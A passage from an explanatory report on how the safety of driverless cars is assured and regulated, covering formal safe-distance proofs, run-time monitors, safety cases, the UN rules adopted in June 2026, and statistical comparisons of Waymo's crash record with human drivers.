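|---|---|
| Original example | 40 metres |
| Front car may brake at 10 metres per second squared | 45 metres |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65 metres |
| Rear car will brake at 7 or more, instead of 4 | 17 metres |

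Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this limitation. A car that prepared for every possibility would have to treat each vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Regulators could also choose different values for rain or ice. The researchers also concede that a car boxed in on all sides can't stop others from hitting it. A proof that the car won't *cause* a crash is useful for assigning blame, but passengers also care about crashes other people cause. A regulator therefore still needs to know how often the assumptions fail on real roads.

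#### Errors in perception

The formula also needs accurate measurements. If the car's sensors measure the front car's speed as 20 metres per second when it is really 18, the true safe distance is 45 metres, and a 40-metre gap is almost 5 metres too short. If the sensors miss the front car, the car cannot apply the rule to it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that sensing is a separate problem, which developers can test on recorded data. They add that at least two independent systems should be able to detect each object. Suppose each of two systems misses a stopped car once in 1,000 encounters. If their errors are independent, both miss it once in a million encounters. But if a tenth of each system's misses come from a shared cause, such as heavy spray, both miss it about once in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

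Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, object that RSS relies on the car's whole perception system, which is probably too complex to verify. The objection is fair, but the proof still helps engineers decide where to concentrate their testing. If its assumptions about other drivers hold and the software follows the rule, a rear-end crash must come from sensing or from the car's own brakes.

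### Run-time monitors

A *run-time monitor* is a separate component that checks a machine's inputs or actions during operation and can trigger a safe response. Developers can keep it small enough to verify even when the rest of the software is too complex. In the Simplex arrangement, a sophisticated controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, trusted one takes over before the machine reaches a state it couldn't recover from. Jackson and colleagues cite the Boeing 777, which has a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747. For a car following another, the RSS distance could mark the point at which a simple braking controller takes over.

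Engineers can also derive a monitor from a proof. Jeannin and colleagues suggest checking each ACAS X instruction against the safe regions and replacing any that fail. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose monitors for the assumptions behind a proof, so that engineers learn when one is false. In the RSS example, such a monitor would record every car that braked harder than 8 metres per second squared.

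A monitor for the school-bus rule could block the car from setting off while its software reports that the signal is on. Such a monitor should have caught the fault in Waymo's recalled software, but it would not help when the software wrongly reports that the signal is off.

#### Missed dangers and needless stops

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to catch real dangers, and to intervene only when something is wrong. They argue that a conventional monitor for a driverless car can't do all three. For example, a monitor might use lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and brake when enough beams hit something within the car's stopping distance. If it waits until 10% of the beams are blocked, it could miss a motorcycle, but if it reacts to only a few, it will brake for snowflakes. Software that can distinguish snow from motorcycles would solve this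 problem, but would be much harder to verify.

Their alternative, *certified control*, leaves the difficult work to the main software. Before the car continues, that software must select lidar readings as evidence that the road is clear and send them to the monitor in a "certificate". The sensor signs the readings digitally so that the software can't invent them. The monitor checks that every reading comes from beyond the stopping distance, that the readings span the lane, and that the gaps between them are small. Any obstacle wider and taller than those gaps would have blocked at least one beam.

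The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller that filtered out the snow. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the argument about gaps for up to 100 readings. They then tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale model car. When they used confetti as snow, the monitor let the car continue. When they made the controller wrongly filter out plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches, the monitor found gaps in the evidence and rejected the certificate.

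These demonstrations showed that the monitor could do both jobs, but the researchers did not measure how often it would fail at either. It can miss a tall, thin pole, and it can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size. It also stops the car, even on a clear road, if the main software fails to assemble good evidence. Stopping may be harmless in a car park, but an unexpected stop on a motorway is dangerous.

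### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors look for inputs unlike those the machine learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several reasons an input may be unfamiliar. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images may include too few examples. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the images include. Faults and changing conditions can make familiar things look unfamiliar, as when a camera blurs or a system trained in daylight runs at night.

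One of the traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition misread 3.6% of German signs, the kind it had trained on, but 11.8% of Belgian signs and 18.5% of Chinese signs. The researchers had removed the foreign signs with no German equivalent, so the network was failing on signs whose meanings it had supposedly learned.

A detector typically scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms. The following invented example uses 100,000 encounters. It assumes that 0.4% of them are unfamiliar, the share estimated earlier for a fleet with 1,000 encounters a day.

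| Threshold | Unfamiliar encounters caught | False-alarm rate | Unfamiliar encounters missed | Needless alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 4 | 9,960 | 4% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 20 | 996 | 28% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 76% |

With the medium threshold, the detector has a false-alarm rate of only 1%, yet almost three-quarters of its alarms are false because unfamiliar encounters are rare. With the low threshold, it misses only four unfamiliar encounters but would cause about 100 needless stops a day across the fleet. Developers should therefore report both error rates and how common unfamiliar encounters are, since the detection rate alone is a poor guide to how the car will behave.

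False alarms are less disruptive when the response is milder. Like the nuclear robot, a car could slow down at a low threshold and stop only at a higher one. It could also wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but it would then have less room to stop.

A detector that flags unfamiliar scenes doesn't reliably identify dangerous ones. A car may handle a strangely painted lorry well. But in Austin, a school bus with its stop arms out may not have been an unfamiliar scene, so such a detector might have raised no alarm.

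## Assembling the safety case and having it judged

In the safety case, the developer draws a conclusion from the many test logs, proofs and reports gathered by the end of testing, and sets out the reasoning so that somebody else can look for faults in it.

### A small safety case

The following invented case covers a single situation, a driverless car meeting a stopped school bus. The top claim is that the car then poses an acceptable risk. Nobody could test that sentence as it stands, so the developer states the context:

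- The car works in Austin, in daylight and no more than light rain, on streets with limits of up to 40 mph.
- It runs release 12 of the driving software.
- "Acceptable" means that the car drives past the bus while its signal is on in no more than one encounter in 100,000.

The developer then divides the top claim into smaller ones:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
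| Domain: the car stays within conditions it can handle | At 40 mph it must recognise the signal from 72 metres, and its cameras are reliable to 80 | Somebody may have measured the cameras only on clean lenses |
| Behaviour: a car that meets the requirements is safe around school buses | Table of hazardous decisions; lawyer's check against the Texas law | The table may omit a hazard |
| Coverage: the scenarios represent the encounters the car will have | Weighted coverage figure; estimate of unseen types | The recordings may come from one school district |
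| Tests: the car meets the requirements | 300,000 simulated encounters with no failures; 60 stops on a track | The simulator may show the lamps too clearly |
| Fallback: if the car can't see the signal, or a part fails, it stays stopped or stops safely | Tests with cameras disconnected; proof of the run-time monitor's rule | The monitor may rely on the same cameras |

The developer also has to argue that the sub-claims together establish the top claim. Here they don't quite do so, because the definition of "acceptable" covers only passing the bus. A car could meet that definition and still brake so sharply that the vehicle behind hits it. The developer must either add a limit for those crashes or narrow the top claim.

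Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram of linked boxes, using Goal Structuring Notation. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that the diagram shows how an argument is arranged but offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Some teams draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

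### Recording doubts with Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the writer justify each step between a claim and its support. It allows five kinds of step, and a *side claim* gives the reason for trusting each one. In the school-bus case, they might look like this:

| Step | Use in the school-bus case | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion: make a vague claim specific | "Acceptable risk" becomes "at most one failure in 100,000 encounters" | This limit is strict enough for a danger to children |
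| Decomposition: split a claim | The top claim becomes five sub-claims | Together they leave nothing out |
| Substitution: replace a claim with a more useful one | "The real car stops at least 10 metres away" becomes "the simulated car stops at least 12 metres away" | The simulated stopping point is wrong by no more than 2 metres |
| Calculation: derive a claim from numbers | No failures in 300,000 runs puts the rate below one in 100,000, at 95% confidence | The runs are independent and occur in realistic proportions |
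| Evidence incorporation: connect a claim to a record | The logs show no failures | The test oracle would have noticed one |

Most of the weak points are in the right-hand column. In a conventional case, the writer could leave all of them unstated.

A doubt that could overturn a claim or a step in the argument is called a *defeater*, and it becomes part of the case. Suppose an engineer suspects that the simulator shows lit lamps too clearly. The team photographs real buses from 72 metres and finds that the software recognises the signal except when the sun is low behind the bus. The team must then fit better cameras, keep the cars off the road at those hours, or record the remaining doubt as a risk it has chosen to accept. Somebody may also challenge the answer, for example by pointing out that every bus in the photographs was clean.

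Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. That is a reasonable aim for a shut-off valve, but a developer who claimed to have reached it for a machine on city streets would probably be wrong, because some encounters there will be of types nobody has recorded.

Assurance 2.0 also lacks guidance on where to look for doubts. Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and Wayve, propose a template that divides the work into requirements, testing and the period after release. At each stage, the team considers six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under "people", a team might ask what happens when a remote assistant gives the wrong answer. The researchers want the template to ensure completeness, but a team can fill in every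 heading and still miss a hazard.

### What UL 4600 and AMLAS require

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, and Philip Koopman was its main author. It requires a safety case that addresses a long list of topics and known pitfalls, though for many of them the developer may instead explain why they don't apply. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular road test. An independent assessor checks the safety case. The developer must also choose measurements that would show after release if a claim was false. The list records what other engineers have learned from their mistakes, which helps a team building its first vehicle. A company could still meet the standard with weak evidence if its assessor was easily satisfied.

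AMLAS, the York group's guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, covers the learned components, while the group's SACE manual covers the whole machine. For the network that recognises the bus's signal, a developer would start from the 72-metre requirement and work out how often, and in what light, the network may miss a signal. The developer then justifies the training data, the training method, and the network's results on images the training team has never seen. The last step is to show that the network still works once installed in the car. Each step produces evidence and a piece of the argument.

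Chen and colleagues describe AMLAS as demanding and largely manual. They add that it concentrates on development and doesn't fully deal with systems that keep learning in use. This gap matters less for a car whose software changes only in numbered releases, because the developer can repeat the AMLAS steps for each release.

### How a reviewer attacks the case

A reviewer of the school-bus case could begin by comparing each piece of evidence with the exact words of the claim it supports. Suppose the evidence is that the cameras recognised 99.9% of school buses. The claim is about the signal, and a car can recognise a bus but misread its lamps. Similarly, if each of the 60 track tests ended when the car came to rest, they provide no evidence that the car *stays* stopped, which matters because Waymo's recalled software failed by setting off too soon.

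Reviewers need more imagination to find missing hazards, because nothing in the file points to them. The developer might have written the table assuming that the car is driving towards the bus. But a driverless taxi also parks at the kerb to pick people up, and a school bus may arrive while it is parked. Pulling out past the bus would be just as dangerous, yet none of the 300,000 simulated encounters would include it. A reviewer who has watched taxis work outside a school is more likely to think of this than one who has only read the file.

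The reviewer should also check which software release the evidence covers. If the cars now run release 14, the simulated runs of release 12 may be out of date, even if the update changed only how the car predicts other drivers' movements. Waymo's August 2025 release changed a prediction method, and that was enough to make its cars drive past school buses. The lawyer's check would still be valid after the update, and the brake measurements probably would be too, but the simulated encounters need repeating. At the speed and price of the truck simulations described earlier, 300,000 runs would take about 3,900 machine-hours and cost about $4,700, so a developer has little excuse for not repeating them.

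The hardest weakness to see is an assumption that several pieces of evidence share. Suppose the simulator, the camera tests and the run-time monitor all use lamp brightness measured on new buses. If older lamps are dimmer, all three could be misleading, just as heavy spray could blind two supposedly independent sensing systems. The case therefore has closer to one independent piece of evidence than three. A reviewer can look for this weakness by supposing an assumption false and crossing out everything that depends on it.

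### Whether safety cases improve safety

Good comparisons of similar machines with and without safety cases are hard to find. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and it has had no offshore disaster on that scale since. But operators also changed their equipment, and a different government body took over inspection, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

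The best-documented failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, an RAF surveillance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

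The review therefore supports doing safety cases well, but it also shows that a bad one can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for hazards. Nancy Leveson of MIT, who developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, has warned that engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather ask them to find ways it could be unsafe.

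Defeaters are meant to counter this confirmation bias, but Chen and colleagues list the bias among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has not yet solved in practice. The people who write the claims usually write the doubts as well, and they can be tempted to choose doubts they can already answer.

One way to measure a review is to plant errors in the safety case beforehand. If the reviewers find eight of ten planted errors, along with 12 genuine ones, the case probably had about 15 genuine errors, so about three remain. This assumes that genuine errors are no harder to find than planted ones, which is optimistic. Even so, the method would expose a reviewer who hadn't read the documents.

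### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the same technical rules twice, as UN Regulation 185 and as Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26. They apply to vehicles that do all the driving themselves, and not to systems that assist a supervising driver. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written about the draft, calls the safety case its "center of gravity". The main requirements fit together as follows:

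- **Safety management system.** The manufacturer must have processes for managing safety from development until after release, and both its own staff and outsiders must audit them periodically. In the school-bus case, an auditor could ask who decides which tests to repeat after an update.
- **Testing.** Evidence must come from credible simulation, test tracks and real roads.
- **Safety case.** The manufacturer must set out claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
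- **In-service reporting.** The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what it learns to revise its analysis of the hazards.

The vehicles must also store safety-related data. Officials assess all this evidence and can ask for demonstrations or further tests, but the rules don't include a fixed list of tests and scores that every vehicle must pass. Such a list would be easy to apply, but it would cover few of the situations a car encounters, and manufacturers could tune their software to it.

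The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, supported adoption but criticised the January draft at length. The draft required manufacturers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without explaining how many scenarios were enough, which the group said created an "infinite test space". It also objected to the unqualified statement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", since no manufacturer can guarantee that.

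The group has an interest in lighter rules, but its point about sufficiency is sound. Two authorities could study the same evidence and disagree about whether it is sufficient, without either breaking the rules. Project Bluebird measured how closely its instructors agreed by having them mark the same runs. Regulators could measure agreement between authorities by giving several of them the same safety case.

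The Alliance also says no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisaged. It adds that the draft didn't specify what qualifications independent reviewers needed or whether they had to come from outside the company. It wants manufacturers to be free to use their own staff as reviewers, provided those staff are separate from the development team. The Nimrod review suggests that being an outsider isn't enough, and that somebody should check what the reviewer read.

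#### How the two versions differ

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that more than half of the agreement's 62 parties voted, and that the vote was unanimous. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. This agreement provides for common rules but not for mutual recognition of approvals.

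Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from defending the same case dozens of times, but it makes every country depend on the authority that granted the approval. Switzerland asked in January whether the rules on authorities' competence also applied to countries that merely receive approved vehicles. Britain's representative replied that they applied only to the approving authority, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). That is logical, but it gives manufacturers a reason to seek the least demanding authority.

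The versions also take effect differently. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but under the formal United Nations notice on Regulation 185, dated 30 July 2026, countries have six months to object, so that version cannot take effect until the end of January 2027. Thirteen of the 62 parties would have to object to block it.

GTR 26 has no equivalent date for manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a successful vote formally establishes a global regulation, and each country is then expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it can't adopt it has to explain why in writing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's delegate said in January that its national rules would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

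### European and American practice

The European Union has approved driverless vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426 since 2022. Its approach is similar to the UN rules but keeps more performance requirements and tests. In the preamble, the European Commission explains that automated driving systems are too complex for requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account crash data and the performance of competent, careful drivers. Vehicles must log events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres together with the software version, so that an investigator can tell whether the manufacturer's documented evidence applies to the software that was driving.

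The scheme has so far allowed only 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle. The European Commission's March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, prepares to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may travel at no more than 30 km/h in a restricted area, which makes fixed tests more practical. Testers place an object in up to eight positions, such as behind a bend on a ramp, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

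Even these tests depend on the manufacturer's argument. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the manufacturer specifies the system can detect and react to. If the manufacturer chose a dummy a metre tall, a pass would not show that the system can detect and react to a crawling baby. The authority therefore has to question the choice of dummy as well as watch the test.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which must be objective and measurable. No federal agency had to approve a safety case before Waymo's cars began sharing roads with school buses. In 2024 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles (Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, 2024).

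| | UN Regulation 185 | GTR 26 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | US federal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the vehicle before sale | Approval authority | Depends on national law | Approval authority | The manufacturer |
| Safety argument | Safety case required | Safety case required where a country adopts this part | Required, alongside tests | Not required |
| Recognition abroad | Other countries applying the regulation | None | Across the EU | None |
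| Position in December 2026 | Due to take effect in late January 2027 | Awaiting national rules | In force | In force |

The United States voted for GTR 26, but Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not adopt it into law. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that NHTSA lacks the legal authority to approve vehicles before release, and suggests that any American requirement for a safety case should be a rule requiring documents that the agency could audit. Such a rule would give investigators a written argument to compare with events, but if nobody read it until something went wrong, it would do little to protect the first people to encounter a fault.

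Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects Britain to use the UN rules for technical approval, with separate authorisation and operator licensing under the Automated Vehicles Act.

### Approval while doubts remain

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) raises a more basic objection to the European approval process. Eriksson, of Lund University, argues that regulators can't fully inspect how a driverless car will behave in an open environment, and that Regulation 2022/1426 does not resolve this uncertainty before approval. The regulation limits where the cars may drive, tests their overall behaviour in scenarios, and leaves the remaining uncertainty to road testing and surveillance after release. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and use and makes the public subjects in an experiment that never formally ends.

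The regulators would accept much of the description. They require manufacturers to report on vehicles in use because documents and tests can't settle everything. They see this reporting as an addition to the evidence required for approval, and Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the new rules, told AFP that the rules were "not a compromise on safety". In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), François Guichard, the working party's secretary, argues that a common framework will increase consumers' confidence and let manufacturers expand safely across markets. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, is more cautious and calls the rules a beginning rather than "definitive validation".

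Eriksson is right that approval leaves real uncertainty, as a driving licence does, and no amount of testing would remove all of it. It is better to ask how much harm an undetected fault could do before somebody noticed it.

The European limit on registrations helps with that. If 1,500 cars each drove 50,000 miles in their first year, they would cover 75 million miles. At the rate for human drivers in America, 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be about one death. If the cars were three times as dangerous, there would be about three, but the regulator still couldn't be sure they were worse than human drivers, because a fleet as safe as human drivers would have three or more deaths in roughly one year in 16. Without a limit, the same fault could be in tens of thousands of cars by the time the figures were clear.

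A limit doesn't answer the consent part of Eriksson's objection, since a child crossing in front of a school bus never agreed to take part. Regulators could partly address this by publishing the doubts that remain when they approve a vehicle, so that people outside the company and the authority would know where to look for problems. Manufacturers would resist, since the Alliance already worries about exposing trade secrets and about lawyers using internal safety analyses against its members.

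Regulators are already revising the UN rules and plan at least two rounds of amendments. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

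## Checking the assurance against the record in service

Once a machine is in use, its developer can compare the safety case with what happens. Among American driverless-car companies, only Waymo publishes the mileage needed for this comparison. Its cars have had very few serious crashes, but they have repeatedly failed around school buses and roadworks.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and each mile carries the same small chance, r, of one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ʳⁿ when r is small. The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which a fleet would have only a 5% chance of getting this far without a death:

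e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3 ÷ n

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to match human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the distance is:

n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance of roughly 275 million miles without a death. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release.

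The calculation leaves out what engineers learned beforehand from simulation, proofs and track tests. It shows only that a fleet with a death rate above the limit would have been unlikely to go so long without a death, not the probability that the fleet is safe.

### Adding the earlier evidence

Bayesian inference assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. Assessors rarely have good grounds for choosing a complete set of starting probabilities, and when deaths are rare, the result depends heavily on their choice.

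*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires assessors to specify only part of their prior beliefs. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a version in which the assessor mainly has to state an engineering goal and a level of confidence that the car already meets it. The method then uses whichever set of prior probabilities consistent with that statement gives the least confidence once the road-test results are taken into account.

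In their example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human one. If nobody has died, the least favourable assumption is that a car that misses the goal is only just worse than a human driver, since a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone by now. The evidence then changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a clean record if the car meets the goal ÷ chance of a clean record if it is just worse than a human)

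Suppose the assessor starts 90% confident, or at odds of 9 to 1. Over 69 million miles, a car that only just meets the goal has a 99% chance of a clean record, and a car just worse than a human has a 47% chance. A clean record raises the odds to 9 × 0.99 ÷ 0.47, or about 19 to 1, so the assessor is now 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

| Starting point | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
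|---|---|
| 90% confident that the car meets the goal | 69 million |
| RAND's method, with no earlier evidence | 275 million |
| 10% confident that the car meets the goal | 476 million |

The saving in the first row comes almost entirely from the assessor's starting belief, since 69 million miles of driving raised confidence only from 90% to 95%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests basing that belief on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. That is reasonable for a simple emergency-braking system, but few driverless cars have been on the road long enough to provide such a history.

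The method also works badly after a death. With the same 90% starting belief, a single death in 271 million miles would reduce the confidence almost to zero. This is because the assessor has set no realistic minimum for a good car's death rate. The least favourable assumption is then that good cars are nearly perfect and only a bad one could have been in a fatal crash. An assessor who expects occasional deaths needs to state a more detailed starting belief.

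### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The table converts Waymo's published rates into approximate numbers of crashes.

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes: human benchmark | Serious crashes: Waymo | Injury crashes: human benchmark | Injury crashes: Waymo |
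|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9 | 1 | 180 | 52 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 32 | 2 | 553 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | 167 | 58 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 4 | 0 | 68 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 2 | 0 | 56 | 7 |

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo's cars operate, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where those cars drive most. An estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes.

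The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because counting crashes would be unfair to Waymo. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles. If a Waymo car travels 100 miles and hits someone else's car, Waymo has had one crash in 100 miles, although its car did no worse than either human driver. Counting crashed vehicles gives one per 100 miles in both cases.

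#### How certain the reduction is

The serious-crash percentages imply three Waymo crashes, against about 58 for human drivers. The Waymo count could easily have been one or six by chance. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the long-run average were 8.8, a fleet would have three or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.6, the fleet would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

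The count of serious crashes may still rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks it "unknown" until it gets one. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the count would double to six, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, the same reduction that *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) reported after 56.7 million miles. The reduction was only 48% for front-to-rear crashes, which now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes. The totals include crashes in which someone else ran into the Waymo car.

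#### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small.

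The study is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage. The researchers also had to decide which minor bumps a reasonable person would have reported, and stricter or looser decisions would change the 68%. The injury figure depends less on judgement, and it is close to Waymo's own figure.

#### Fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because it considers the mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) counts two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, one involving seven cars in San Francisco and the other in Tempe, Arizona. Waymo was not directly responsible for either. In August 2026, after the period in the table, a man died in Dallas after a car struck him, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit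 by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is worse than the rate for American drivers, who travel about 80 million miles per death. But with only two crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. The comparison also favours human drivers because it counts involvement in fatal crashes for Waymo but deaths for humans, and many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle.

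If those two were still the only fatal crashes at the end of June, the 95% upper limit would be 6.3 ÷ 271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. That is about twice RAND's human rate, so Waymo cannot yet make RAND's claim, even though it has driven almost exactly the distance RAND specified. Philip Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will require about 2 billion miles. At the fleet's pace in spring 2026, that would take more than eight years.

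### Objections to the comparison

Henry Liu, who proposed the national driving test for automated cars, told Zipper that it isn't fair to compare Waymo with human driving in general, because Waymo has driven mostly on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's benchmark largely accounts for this by excluding freeways and matching locations. It doesn't adjust for time of day because the state mileage figures are annual averages, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Liu also wants controlled experiments and the raw data. Waymo points to its published files, which let other people repeat the calculations but not inspect what the cars' sensors recorded.

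Koopman objects that empty cars make the injury figures look better. In California, Waymo's cars spend about half their mileage without a passenger, and they never carry a driver. Koopman estimates that a robotaxi should therefore do a third as much harm to its occupants as an ordinary taxi if both crash equally often. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which an airbag fired in any vehicle were also down by 82%, so empty seats can't explain most of the improvement.

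Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company can't call its cars safe without explaining how much remote staff help them. Waymo cites an outside audit that found its remote assistance follows industry best practice. Such an audit doesn't establish how many crashes the remote staff prevented or caused. The crash record therefore applies to the cars and the staff together, and a change in staffing could affect it as much as a change in software.

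The average human driver is also a lenient standard, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage figures to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. But even if such drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average, the benchmark would be 29 serious crashes instead of 58, and Waymo's three would still be about 90% fewer.

### Software updates, new cities and freeways

Waymo has changed its software many times and keeps expanding to new places, but all these calculations treat the 271.3 million miles as one long test of one car on one kind of road. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that splitting the record makes each part too small to analyse, and that it evaluates every release separately before using it.

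Resetting the count is more practical for serious crashes than for deaths. Waymo's figures through March 2026 also imply three serious crashes, so it appears to have had no more in the next 51 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had at least eight. Under the rule for a clean record, the upper limit for that quarter is 3 ÷ 8, or about 38% of the human rate, so one quarter is enough to show a large improvement in serious crashes. For deaths, a fleet driving 51 million miles a quarter would need 16 months without a death to cover RAND's distance, but Waymo began replacing the release that caused the school-bus recall after 11 weeks.

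Zhao and Salako's group suggest a compromise in which the assessor carries over some confidence, depending on how the old and new failure rates are likely to be related. In a simple version, an assessor who is 95% sure that the old software meets the criterion and 90% sure that an update made it no worse can be at least 85% sure that the new software meets the criterion. After three such updates, that minimum falls to 65%. Repeating the tests after each update can restore some of the lost confidence.

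The group also describes an argument that the failure rate can be treated as constant despite updates because simple backup systems may catch the learning software's errors. That could be true of collisions, but in the case of the school-bus fault, no backup kept the cars stopped.

A new city raises a similar problem, because the fleet has driven relatively few miles there. Waymo has had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have about a 15% chance of having none. Injury crashes are more informative, since Waymo has had seven there and human drivers would be expected to have 56. The average across all areas is little help, because three areas account for 89% of the miles and a fault that occurred only in Atlanta would hardly change it.

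The comparison provides no evidence about freeways, because Waymo restricts it to surface streets until it has more freeway miles. On freeways, speeds are higher, stopping takes longer, and a closed lane may be marked only by a row of cones.

### Three recalls

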